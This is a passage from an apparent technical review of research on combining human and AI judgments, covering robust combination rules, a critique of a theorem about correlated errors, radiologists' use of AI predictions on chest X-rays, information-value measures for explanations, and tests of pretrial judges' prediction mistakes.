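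In their example, a health agency must decide which patients to treat when each is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. One study found a cough in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and another found a fever in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough averages 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever averages 6.5.

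If the symptoms are independent within each disease, the best policy is to treat everyone except patients who have a fever and no cough, which averages 8.75. That policy could average anything from 7.5 to 10, depending on the true correlation, and only the cough policy guarantees 8.5. The informed-agent benchmark for someone who sees both symptoms also depends on the correlation and lies between 8.5 and 10, so two studies that each measured one symptom perfectly would not determine it.

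More actions can make a second source useful. If the agency also has a flu treatment with matching payoffs, it can use coughs to decide on one treatment and fevers to decide on the other. De Oliveira and colleagues show that this guarantees 17, compared with 15 from either symptom alone.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* instead assumes that the decision-maker knows everything about the joint distribution except how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask an AI to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its predictions with their own, but someone has to run the experiments to find out whether the AI is right. The paper examines when the decision-maker can be sure of improving on their own predictions, which is a weaker goal than beating the better of the human and the AI.

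For numerical predictions with normally distributed errors and a squared-error score, the proposed rule takes the part of the AI's prediction that the human's prediction doesn't explain, and adds a small multiple of it to the human's prediction. The rule is certain to help if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and the two parties' errors are not positively correlated. With positively correlated errors, improvement is certain only if

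γ < δ × (share of the variance in the human's predictions that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, this simplifies to a more intuitive condition: even in the worst case, the AI's predictions must covary more with the truth than with the human's predictions. An AI that mostly agrees with the human gives no such assurance, however accurate it may turn out to be.

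An informed agent needs much less to benefit. Any relation between the unexplained part of the AI's prediction and the truth is enough, even a negative one, because the agent knows which way to adjust.

In the paper's forecasting tests, people's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the language models (GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini) on questions about future events. If an error is simply the forecast minus the outcome, part of this figure is an artefact, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation was only 0.22 for predictions of social-science results. Of the prompts meant to lower the correlation, only the one that asked for contrarian reasoning about the social-science results made it negative. With that prompt, the robust rule reduced the mean squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human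 predictions alone.

### A claimed limit on correlated errors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a much stronger claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (They are not the Guo and Wu who developed the reliance framework.) According to their theorem, when the correlation between the two parties' errors on yes-or-no questions is at or above a certain threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better party.

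The theorem is contradictory as printed. According to the theorem, every rule scores strictly less than the better party when the correlation is strictly above the threshold. But the permitted rules include always following the better party, which, also according to the theorem, matches that party's score. The theorem could show at most that no rule scores higher than the better party.

The threshold formula also fails at higher accuracies. When both parties have accuracy a, it reduces to a²/(1 − a), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 2.25 at 75% and 3.2 at 80%. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out above about 62% accuracy. The text instead gives a threshold of 0.8 at 80% accuracy. A footnote limits the formula to parties near chance, but the paper's main example is two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. The paper concludes that they probably can't improve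 by combining their answers if their errors have a correlation of 0.80, but can if the correlation is 0.40.

Even the weaker version of the claim fails for two equally accurate parties in the paper's model. Each party's confidence in that model comes from a normally distributed impression of the case, which a rule can recover from the confidence. Averaging two equally good impressions cancels some noise unless the noise is identical. If the impressions are jointly normal, the best rule for the two radiologists scores about 77.3% when their errors have a correlation of 0.40, and about 75.2% when the correlation is 0.80. The gain from combining their impressions shrinks steadily as the correlation rises, and reaches zero only at a correlation of 1.

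For parties of unequal strength, the formula from Steyvers and colleagues gives a similar answer. If the human is the stronger party, combining raises r² above the human's own value by

(a_AI − ρ·a_H)² / [σ²(1 − ρ²)]

which is never negative. It is zero only when ρ equals a_AI/a_H. If the AI has 80% of the human's strength, for example, it adds nothing at a correlation of exactly 0.8, but it helps at 0.4 and helps slightly more at 0.95. At such a high correlation, the AI's score is mostly a reading of noise that the human shares, so the best rule *subtracts* part of it. This requires accurate knowledge of the correlation, and someone who treated the two scores as separate evidence would add the AI's score instead.

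Guo, Wu and Yiu also checked the threshold on 4,000 human–AI pairs from Steyvers and colleagues' image data. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better party, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). This supports the view that highly correlated errors leave little to gain, but the interval doesn't rule out a small gain.

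## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI predictions

The rules in the previous section combine human and AI answers by formula, but doctors usually see the AI's prediction and combine it with their own judgment themselves. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well radiologists do this and estimated how well a rational agent could have done with the same information.

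In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. There were four conditions: the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that estimates the chance of various findings from the X-ray alone. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

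Most of the radiologists, 159, each read X-rays of 60 patients, 15 per condition, and never saw the same patient twice. To compare a radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI, the researchers used two other groups. A group of 33 read X-rays of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read X-rays of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

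### The correct diagnosis and the effect of the AI

Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at another hospital to read every case with its clinical history, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this standard. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal heart or central chest). By the specialists' standard, 14.7% of these were present.

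With the specialists' judgment as the standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it. It was better than only 43% when the researchers used the average judgment of the other participants instead.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their estimates towards them, reducing the average gap by about 18%, but their estimates came no closer to the correct diagnosis. If a finding that is present counts as 100% and an absent one as 0%, the estimates of radiologists with only the X-ray were off by 22.6 percentage points on average. Adding the clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, while adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

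The average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when its predicted chance of a finding was near zero, and did harm when the prediction was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists can't have been Bayesians with correct beliefs, since extra information never makes such an agent perform worse.

The average miss doesn't establish this by itself, because a better estimate can have a larger average miss. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 15%, then raises it to 40% after seeing the AI's prediction, and 40% is correct for patients like this one. The expected miss rises from 43 points to 48. Someone who answered 0% for every patient without looking would miss by 14.7 points on average, far less than the radiologists did. The bonus that some participants could earn used squared error, which rewards honest estimates. A comparison with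 an estimated Bayesian on the same measure is more informative.

### Building a Bayesian radiologist

The calculation uses log odds. The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. By Bayes' rule, an agent who knows the radiologist's information and then sees the AI's prediction should have

log odds with the AI = log odds without the AI + log [ π(s_AI | present, s_H) / π(s_AI | absent, s_H) ]

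where s_AI is the AI's prediction and s_H is the radiologist's information. The last term is the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Nobody can observe everything a radiologist notices in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate this term indirectly:

1. They use the probabilities that the radiologist gave without the AI, for all findings, as a summary of what the radiologist knew about the patient.
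2. They train a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' diagnosis from those probabilities, the AI's predictions and the radiologist's identity. Its prediction for a patient is the Bayesian's estimate.
3. They subtract the log odds of the radiologist's unaided estimate from the log odds of the Bayesian's estimate. The difference is the AI's added evidence.
4. They calculate how much evidence the AI's prediction would provide if it were independent of the radiologist's information. For this, they compare the odds of the finding given the AI's prediction alone with the odds among all patients.

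Comparing steps 3 and 4 shows how much the overlap matters for each patient. Some overlap is likely because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image, and it does appear in the data. Even among patients without a finding, radiologists gave higher unaided estimates when the AI's estimates were higher.

The model makes predictions only for patients left out of its training, so, unlike the case-by-case estimates of reliance, it can't memorise their diagnoses. More importantly, Step 3 uses the radiologists' unaided estimates without correcting them, although radiologists overestimated how likely these findings were, giving them an average probability of 23%. Some of what the method counts as evidence added by the AI therefore just corrects the radiologists' bias.

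The Bayesian also knows the joint distribution, which the radiologists had little chance to learn. Their training covered the AI's accuracy and included 50 example X-rays with its predictions, but it didn't show them how the AI's errors related to their own. Without such knowledge, hardly any rule for combining two forecasts is safe, by the no free lunch theorem. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI.

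### Treating the AI as a second, independent opinion

To describe what the radiologists actually did, the researchers fitted the equation

log odds with the AI = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

to 11,420 pairs of estimates from the radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1, and the evidence is the figure from step 3. The equation fitted the radiologists' estimates much better with the figure from step 4, which ignores the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. According to this model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and also treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen.

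Suppose a finding is present in 15% of all patients, but in 30% of those for whom the AI makes a certain prediction. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the finding. But a radiologist who already puts the chance at 40% after studying the same image might have expected a higher prediction, in which case they should lower their estimate. Someone who treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight raises the estimate to 62%. With the weights fitted to the radiologists, it rises to 47%. If the estimate should have fallen, both changes are in the wrong direction, though the second is a smaller mistake.

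Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make assistance harmful if the person weighs their own information correctly. Such a person's belief moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the new decision is the one a Bayesian would make. If the person also ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, their belief can move in the wrong direction.

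The evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI's predictions. When the researchers corrected the unaided estimates for bias, the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. But its weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own information, so most of the apparent underweighting disappeared.

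The researchers then sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap would distort the AI's evidence, and compared the AI's effect on radiologists with its effect on the estimated Bayesian. Negative numbers are improvements.

| If one ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence | Share of cases | Change in radiologists' average miss | Change for the Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has the right direction and isn't too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
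| has the right direction but is too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| has the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Averaged using their shares as weights, these figures show that the AI reduces the Bayesian's average miss by 7.7 points, about a third of the radiologists' miss without it, while the radiologists gain nothing. Part of the 7.7 points comes from correcting the radiologists' overestimates, so it overstates the value of the AI's predictions. But in the last row, the predictions help the Bayesian considerably and make the radiologists worse. A researcher who computed only the benchmark would have expected assistance to work well in those cases.

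### Who should read which patients

The AI's predictions can also determine who makes the diagnosis. For each possible prediction, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient, and estimated from the participants' recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a missed finding.

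If missing an airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI alone should read almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51%. They should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. When the cost is high, dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI leads to better decisions than having radiologists read everything, and saves about $4.90 per patient.

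If radiologists were Bayesian, there would be no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them, so the best policy would send every case that the AI didn't decide alone to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a Bayesian radiologist would reach the same decision. A hospital that planned around this rational benchmark would show radiologists predictions that, on this evidence, it should withhold.

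The analysis treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists read a case the same way whether or not they know that the AI has passed it to them. The results also depend on an old AI. Part of the experiment took place in the first half of 2022, according to the trial registration *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), and it might be better to give a current system a larger share of the cases.

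*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later experiment on online fact-checking, which led to a different recommendation about showing the prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident, and otherwise to give the case to a person along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when its prediction was confident.

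### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* has a general formula for how informative advice can do harm:

improvement from AI advice = value of the AI's information − distortion

The value of the AI's information is what a rational agent with the person's knowledge would gain from seeing the advice. The distortion is the average distance between that agent's answer and the person's. The advice makes the person's answers worse whenever the distortion is larger than the value of the information. This rule is exact for squared error and some related measures, but not for the average absolute error used in the X-ray experiment.

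The paper considers a case in which a person and an AI estimate a number from separate pieces of evidence, or cues, some of which they share. Each averages the cues it has. The person knows how accurate the AI is but treats its estimate as independent of their own.

For example, suppose the number varies around a known long-run average with a variance of 100, and each cue also has an error variance of 100. The person has nine cues and the long-run average, which are ten equally good estimates. Averaging them gives a mean squared error of 100/10 = 10. The AI has five cues, four of which the person already has.

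If the person takes the AI's estimate as five new cues, they believe they are averaging fifteen figures. In fact there are only eleven. Seven of them get a weight of 1/15, and the four shared cues get 2/15 because the person counts them twice. The mean squared error is

100 × (7 × 1² + 4 × 2²) / 15² = 10.2

which is slightly worse than without the AI. A rational agent who knows about the overlap gives the AI's estimate less weight and gets the error down to 9.7. (With the cues listed separately, the error would be 9.1, but the AI gives only their average.) The value of the AI's information is therefore 0.3 and the distortion is 0.5, a net loss of 0.2.

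A stronger AI can help the same person. Suppose it has ten cues and the person already has eight of them, so the overlap is still 80%.

| Mean squared error | AI with 5 cues | AI with 10 cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AI alone | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| Person who double-counts | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Rational agent with both estimates | 9.7 | 8.8 |

With the stronger AI, even the person who double-counts achieves complementarity, though only just.

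The general conditions use precision, which is one divided by the error variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of the long-run average, τ_H that of the person's cues together, and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The advice helps a person who double-counts if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

which is always true when less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's. The AI alone does better than the person with its advice if

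2λτ_A(τ₀ + τ_A) > τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A)

The person and the AI achieve complementarity between these two limits. At 80% overlap, an AI in the example must have more than 6 cues and at most 10. No AI falls between the limits if λ is at least ½ + τ_H / 2(τ₀ + τ_H), which is 95% here. In all these cases, a rational agent gains from the advice as long as the AI has some new information.

The paper concludes that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually outperform the person it advises. This assumes that the AI can get enough cues. If much of what the person knows is unavailable to the AI, such as what a doctor notices in a physical examination, the AI may run out of new cues before it outperforms the person.

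### Differences between radiologists, and changes with experience

Some radiologists gained more from the AI than others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the X-ray experiment and counted any probability above 50% as a yes. Across 15 findings, the radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. (This is a lenient measure, since most findings are rare. By a rough calculation from the published rates, someone who always answered no would be right about 94% of the time.)

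Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more. At a given level of calibration, less accurate radiologists improved more. Both patterns are statistically significant in the full data, but neither is significant in the largest of the three groups alone. The patterns are plausible because radiologists need some idea of their own reliability to decide how much weight to give an adviser.

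Radiologists may also change how they use an AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

Trusting the AI more corrects underweighting, but it doesn't help people recognize which evidence they have already counted. In the example with five AI cues, a person who double-counts evidence but gives the AI only 30% of the proper weight has an error of 9.7, almost exactly the same as the rational agent's. If this person learns to give the AI full weight but still ignores the overlap, their error rises to 10.2, which is higher than it would be without the AI.

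## Measuring what each party's decisions add

A hospital choosing between two equally accurate AI systems would do better with the one that provides more information that its radiologists lack. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. The same researchers devised the benchmark that picks either the human's answer or the AI's, but here their rational agent treats each party's decisions as signals and may take any permitted action.

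### Added value

Let D be the decisions already on record and V some other signal. The value that V adds to D is

added value = R(D and V together) − R(D)

where R is the informed-agent benchmark. R(D) is the calibrated behavioural score from the chart experiments, so the formula compares the best use of the decisions alone with the best use of the decisions and V. D can come from a human, an AI or a team, and V can be a feature of the case or another party's decisions.

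In the flight example, a traveller might book unless there is a storm. This traveller's decisions would reveal only whether there is a storm.

| What the agent sees | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.050 |
| Traveller's decisions | 0.270 |
| AI's flag | 0.342 |
| Both | 0.402 |

The flag adds 0.132 to the traveller's decisions, and the decisions add 0.060 to the flag. The flag would be worth 0.292 to an agent who sees neither, so more than half of its value overlaps with the information in the decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives how the value an AI adds changes when a rational person estimates a number. The AI adds more as it becomes more accurate, and less as its information overlaps more with the person's or as the person becomes more expert.

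Guo and colleagues interpret a small added value as a sign that the signal is worth little or that the decision-maker has already exploited it. But the added value can also be small when the decision-maker uses the signal badly. A traveller who books in storms and declines in clear weather averages −0.330, yet a weather report adds nothing to their decisions, because those decisions already identify the weather perfectly.

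Signals can also be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. If the state is whether two coins landed on the same side, seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. Guo and colleagues divide the credit among signals using the Shapley value, which averages what a signal adds over every order in which the agent could receive them. The flag adds 0.292 if it comes first and 0.132 if it comes after the weather, so its Shapley value is 0.212. The weather's is 0.140.

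Another measure applies to a single value of a signal. When the AI doesn't flag a flight, an agent who already has the traveller's decision acts no differently, so the missing flag adds nothing. When the AI does flag a flight, the agent declines it even in clear weather, and gains 0.347 per flagged flight on average. Guo and colleagues build an explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, on this measure. The existing method, SHAP, divides an AI's prediction among the features it uses, for example by showing how many dollars a garage adds to a predicted house price. ILIV-SHAP instead divides the prediction's added value among the features.

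### Estimating it from data

The flight table gives the joint distribution, but researchers usually have only a list of cases. Guo and colleagues estimate the added value in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the state from D and V.
2. Train another model to predict the state from D alone.
3. For each case, find the best action according to each model's prediction, and score both actions against the true state.
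4. Average the differences between the two scores.

They advise cross-validating the models so that neither predicts cases it was trained on. This avoids the problem with the case-by-case benchmark for reliance, which treated past outcomes as known in advance.

The estimate of added value can still be too low if the model in step 1 misses information in V, or too high if the model in step 2 makes poor use of the decisions.

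Guo and colleagues prove that the estimate can fall only slightly short if the model in step 1 is well calibrated. However, the proof compares the model's actions only with relabelled versions of them, such as booking wherever the model's action is to decline. In the flight example, a model that gives every flight a 30% chance of delay is perfectly calibrated, but using it makes the estimated value of every signal zero.

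### House prices in Ames

To test the measure, Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant first estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then saw an AI's prediction for each house and revised the estimate. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials and finish, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so participants could make little sense of them.

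One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, 14.30% and 14.51% of the price. But the AI with six features could reduce the error of an agent who already had the human estimates by 4.61 percentage points, compared with only 2.00 points for the AI with four.

One group of participants saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw SHAP values. A third group saw SHAP values with the features ranked by ILIV-SHAP and the most valuable ones highlighted. The table shows how much participants' errors fell from their first estimates, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

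| | AI with six features | AI with four features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| With SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All participants | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI with more to add leads to greater improvements. The data give this little support, because the overall difference between the two AIs is only 0.28 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.56 after correction for multiple comparisons, about 0.14 before). Without the new explanation, the AI with less to add did slightly better. One possible reason is that participants had little to gain from the extra information. Under the bonus formula, making the best use of what the AI added to their own estimates was worth about 11 cents with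 the stronger signal and 6 cents with the weaker one.

The evidence for the new explanation is better. With the six-feature AI, the new explanation improved on SHAP alone by a statistically significant margin of about one point. But the significance tests treat a participant's 12 estimates as if they came from 12 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The new explanation also ranked and highlighted features, which the SHAP display did not, so part of the benefit may come from the layout. With the four-feature AI, participants who saw the new explanation improved by 0.9 points less than those who saw SHAP alone.

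None of these figures shows complementarity, because they compare the team only with the unaided human. The most successful group reduced its error by 6.94 percentage points, so it beat its AI's error of 14.30% only if its unaided error was below about 21%.

Another published figure suggests that it didn't, at least on a simple average. This group's final estimates differed from the AI's predictions by an average of 30.3% of the house price. If the AI's average error on these houses was 14.3%, the final estimates must have missed the true price by at least 16.0% on average. A few extreme estimates probably caused this, since three quarters of the final estimates were within about 25% of the AI's. The statistical model behind the table gives extreme estimates like these less weight.

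Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, with complementary information built in. They also looked at existing data from 1,088 people who received AI advice on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The AI had the most to add on questions about art, where people also improved most. But between the two tasks where it had the least to add, people improved more on the one where it could add less, and four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

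A follow-up, *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tunes a language model with complementary information as the reward, so that the model learns to produce signals that add to existing decisions.

### X-rays and fake videos

Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to hospital records, to find how much five image classifiers could add to radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. The state was whether blood tests indicated a heart problem, so this analysis, unlike the radiology experiment, did not need other doctors' opinions as its standard. A simple program labeled each report "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", and these labels served as the human decisions.

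On 12,229 test images, each classifier added at least 20% of the available information value beyond what the labels contained. The labels also added information value to every classifier. The labels probably understate what radiologists could add, because each one reduces a whole report to one word, and nobody had asked the radiologists to predict the blood tests.

One classifier could add slightly more than the others, and Guo and colleagues checked whether this depended on how bad each kind of error is. They used simple payoff rules in which the best action changes at a single threshold, such as treating a patient if the chance of a heart problem is above 20%. Any payoff rule for a yes-or-no state is equivalent to a mixture of such rules. The same classifier could add the most at every threshold they tried, so in this sample it was more informative in Blackwell's sense. A hospital could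 therefore prefer it without first agreeing on how bad each error is.

The other analysis used data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or AI-generated fakes. They first gave a probability on their own, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The AI was right on about 65% of videos in an earlier test.

| Decisions | Share of available information value |
| --- | --- |
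| Human alone | about 15% |
| AI alone | about 65% |
| Human after seeing the AI's prediction | about 30% |

An agent who sees only the assisted answers therefore gets less than half as much value as one who sees the AI's predictions. The participants lost much of the information in those predictions, either by disregarding them or by mixing them with their own judgment in a way that an agent can't undo. Guo and colleagues take the result as support for the view that people simply rely on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them, but answers copied from the AI would have contained its full 65%.

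These shares don't show that the assisted people performed worse than the AI. The original study, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), found that people and the AI were similarly accurate, and that people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than either alone. The shares are consistent with this because information value measures what a rational agent could do with a set of answers. If an AI gives a 60% chance of being fake to videos that are nearly always fake and 40% to videos that are nearly always genuine, its own score is poor, but an agent who knows this can score almost perfectly.

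The AI's share may also be too high, for the same reason as the reliance benchmark on the LSAT questions. An AI always gives the same prediction for the same video, so if many participants judged the same few videos, a flexible model could learn the correct answer for each exact percentage the AI predicted.

### What "full information" includes

The percentages depend on what counts as full information, which is set at 100%. In the video analysis, full information means the human, AI and assisted answers plus seven features that researchers coded by hand, such as whether the video was blurry or showed a flickering face. In the X-ray analysis, it means the radiologists' labels and the predictions of the five classifiers. Unlike an oracle, an agent with this information is still uncertain about many cases.

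A sixth classifier that detected something new would raise the upper bound and lower everyone's share, even if nobody's decisions changed. Seven yes-or-no features also can't describe everything in a video. If a viewer notices that the lips don't match the words, this counts towards full information only as far as it affects a recorded answer.

The choice of features also limits what researchers can learn about how people decide. Guo and colleagues found that knowing whether a face flickers would add more to the human answers than to the AI's, which suggests that the AI already picks up on flickering that people often miss. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the analysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues, suggests using such gaps to choose what an explanation should draw attention to. But a coded feature may stand in for something that nobody coded, such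 as poor lighting.

The fitted model matters too. For the X-ray data, Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the images with three kinds of model:

| Model | Average score | Estimated information value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.841 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, so a signal worth a fixed number of points could be a much larger share of one total than of another. The figures also seem inconsistent. Always answering 50% scores 0.75 under this scoring rule, so the gradient-boosting model gained at most 0.091 over an agent with no signal, if both columns describe the same patients. The neural network has the highest score but the lowest information value, which is impossible if all three share the same baseline.

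### When people know more than the record

Guo and colleagues say their upper bound holds whatever process people use to make decisions. This is true only if the agent has all the information people have. A participant may know something that is in neither the recorded features nor their first answer, and use it later.

Suppose the traveller also checks whether the plane has arrived from its previous flight, a fact the researchers don't record. This makes no difference in storms. The 80 flights in clear weather divide as follows.

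| Clear weather | Late | On time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI flag, plane has arrived | 2 | 10 |
| AI flag, plane hasn't arrived | 12 | 2 |
| No flag, plane has arrived | 0 | 30 |
| No flag, plane hasn't arrived | 1 | 23 |

Before seeing the flags, the traveller should book all of these flights. Even when the plane hasn't arrived, only 13 of 38 flights (34%) run late, just under the 36% at which declining becomes better. So the traveller's first answers don't show whether the plane has arrived. But after seeing the flags, the traveller should decline a flagged flight if the plane hasn't arrived and book it if it has.

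This traveller averages 0.466. An agent who sees the weather, the flag and the traveller's first answers averages 0.402, so the traveller beats the supposed upper bound by 0.064. The whole difference comes from the traveller knowing whether the plane has arrived, which the agent can't see.

More detailed first answers would help. If the traveller had first stated the chance of delay, the answer would have been 5% or 34%, depending on the plane, and the agent could have used it. Another remedy is to show the agent the final answers as well, as the video analysis does. No participant can then beat the bound in expectation, because the agent could copy their final answer. But this bound includes private information only as far as these participants used it, and other people with the same information might do better.

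Researchers can sometimes detect private information from people's decisions. Guo and colleagues propose measuring what human decisions add to all the recorded signals. If the decisions add anything, people probably know something that isn't in the record, although the fitted model may also have missed a pattern in the recorded signals. In the flight example, the first answers would add nothing and the final ones would add 0.064.

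*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers private information from the perspective of a designer whose algorithm shows people selected features of a case. Private information can only reduce a rational person's expected squared error, so a designer who assumes the person has none is planning for the worst case. For the same reason, a benchmark that leaves out private information gives a lower bound on how well a rational person could perform.

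### Testing judges who may have private information

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial may learn things in court that no dataset records. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for mistakes that allows for this by checking whether *any* private information could justify a judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge wants to detain defendants who would fail to appear in court and release the others. A rational judge releases defendants whose chance of failing to appear is below some threshold. Whatever the judge knows, the average chance must then be at or below the threshold in every released group and at or above it in every detained group. If the average chance is higher in some released group than in some detained group, no threshold fits the decisions, and the judge must have misjudged the risks.

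Researchers can't observe how many detained defendants would have failed to appear, but they can bound this number if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants whose records suggest a low risk, and 5% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. A more lenient judge, with similar defendants, releases 96%, and 7% of the whole group are released and fail to appear.

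Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the failure-to-appear rate for the whole group is at most 7 + 4 = 11%. The stricter judge's detained defendants can account for at most 6 of those 11 percentage points, so at most 6/20, or 30%, of them would have failed to appear. If 40% of the high-risk defendants whom the stricter judge releases fail to appear, that judge's threshold would have to be both at most 30% and at least 40%, which is impossible.

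The test needs an assumption about preferences, because almost any pattern of decisions can be rational if a judge may have a different threshold for every kind of defendant. Rambachan therefore lets the threshold depend on a few characteristics, such as race and age, and assumes that the other recorded characteristics matter only for predicting whether the defendant will appear. The test also needs the limits on the missing outcomes, because without them the data could not rule out that every detained defendant would have failed to appear.

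Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York City judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013, who decided 243,118 cases in the sample. A statistical model, trained on defendants released by other judges, sorted the defendants into ten levels of risk.

| Threshold may depend on | Share of judges who fail the test |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

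These shares are corrected for the number of judges tested. Without that correction, about half of the judges fail. They fail because they treated the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risks too much alike. A judge who passes may still have made mistakes, because private information could appear to justify decisions that were in fact poor.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain how a rational judge could appear to make mistakes. Unrecorded family circumstances might make a defendant more likely to miss court and detention more harmful, as could be true of a single parent. A judge who released such defendants despite the risk might be doing so out of concern for their children.

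The method also gives a lower bound on the loss from a judge's mistakes, and so on the judge's distance from an informed agent. This bound holds whatever else the judge knew. If preferences may depend on race and age, Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that eliminating the mistakes of the median judge among those who failed before the correction would be worth at least as much as a 9.9-point reduction in the share of released defendants who fail to appear.

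Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing these judges with an algorithm. Letting the algorithm decide only the cases with very low or very high predicted risk was never worse than leaving those cases to the judges, and it improved worst-case welfare by up to 20%. But if the algorithm decided every case, worst-case welfare could fall by up to 25%, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

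The same reasoning is easier to apply in an experiment where researchers know every outcome and the payoffs fix the threshold. In the flight example, at most 36% of the flights travellers book in any group with the same recorded signals should run late, apart from chance, whatever private information the travellers have. The traveller who checks the plane books 12 of the 26 flagged flights in clear weather, and 2 of those 12 (17%) run late. If someone booked 12 of the 26 at random, about 54% would run late, and no private information could justify those bookings.

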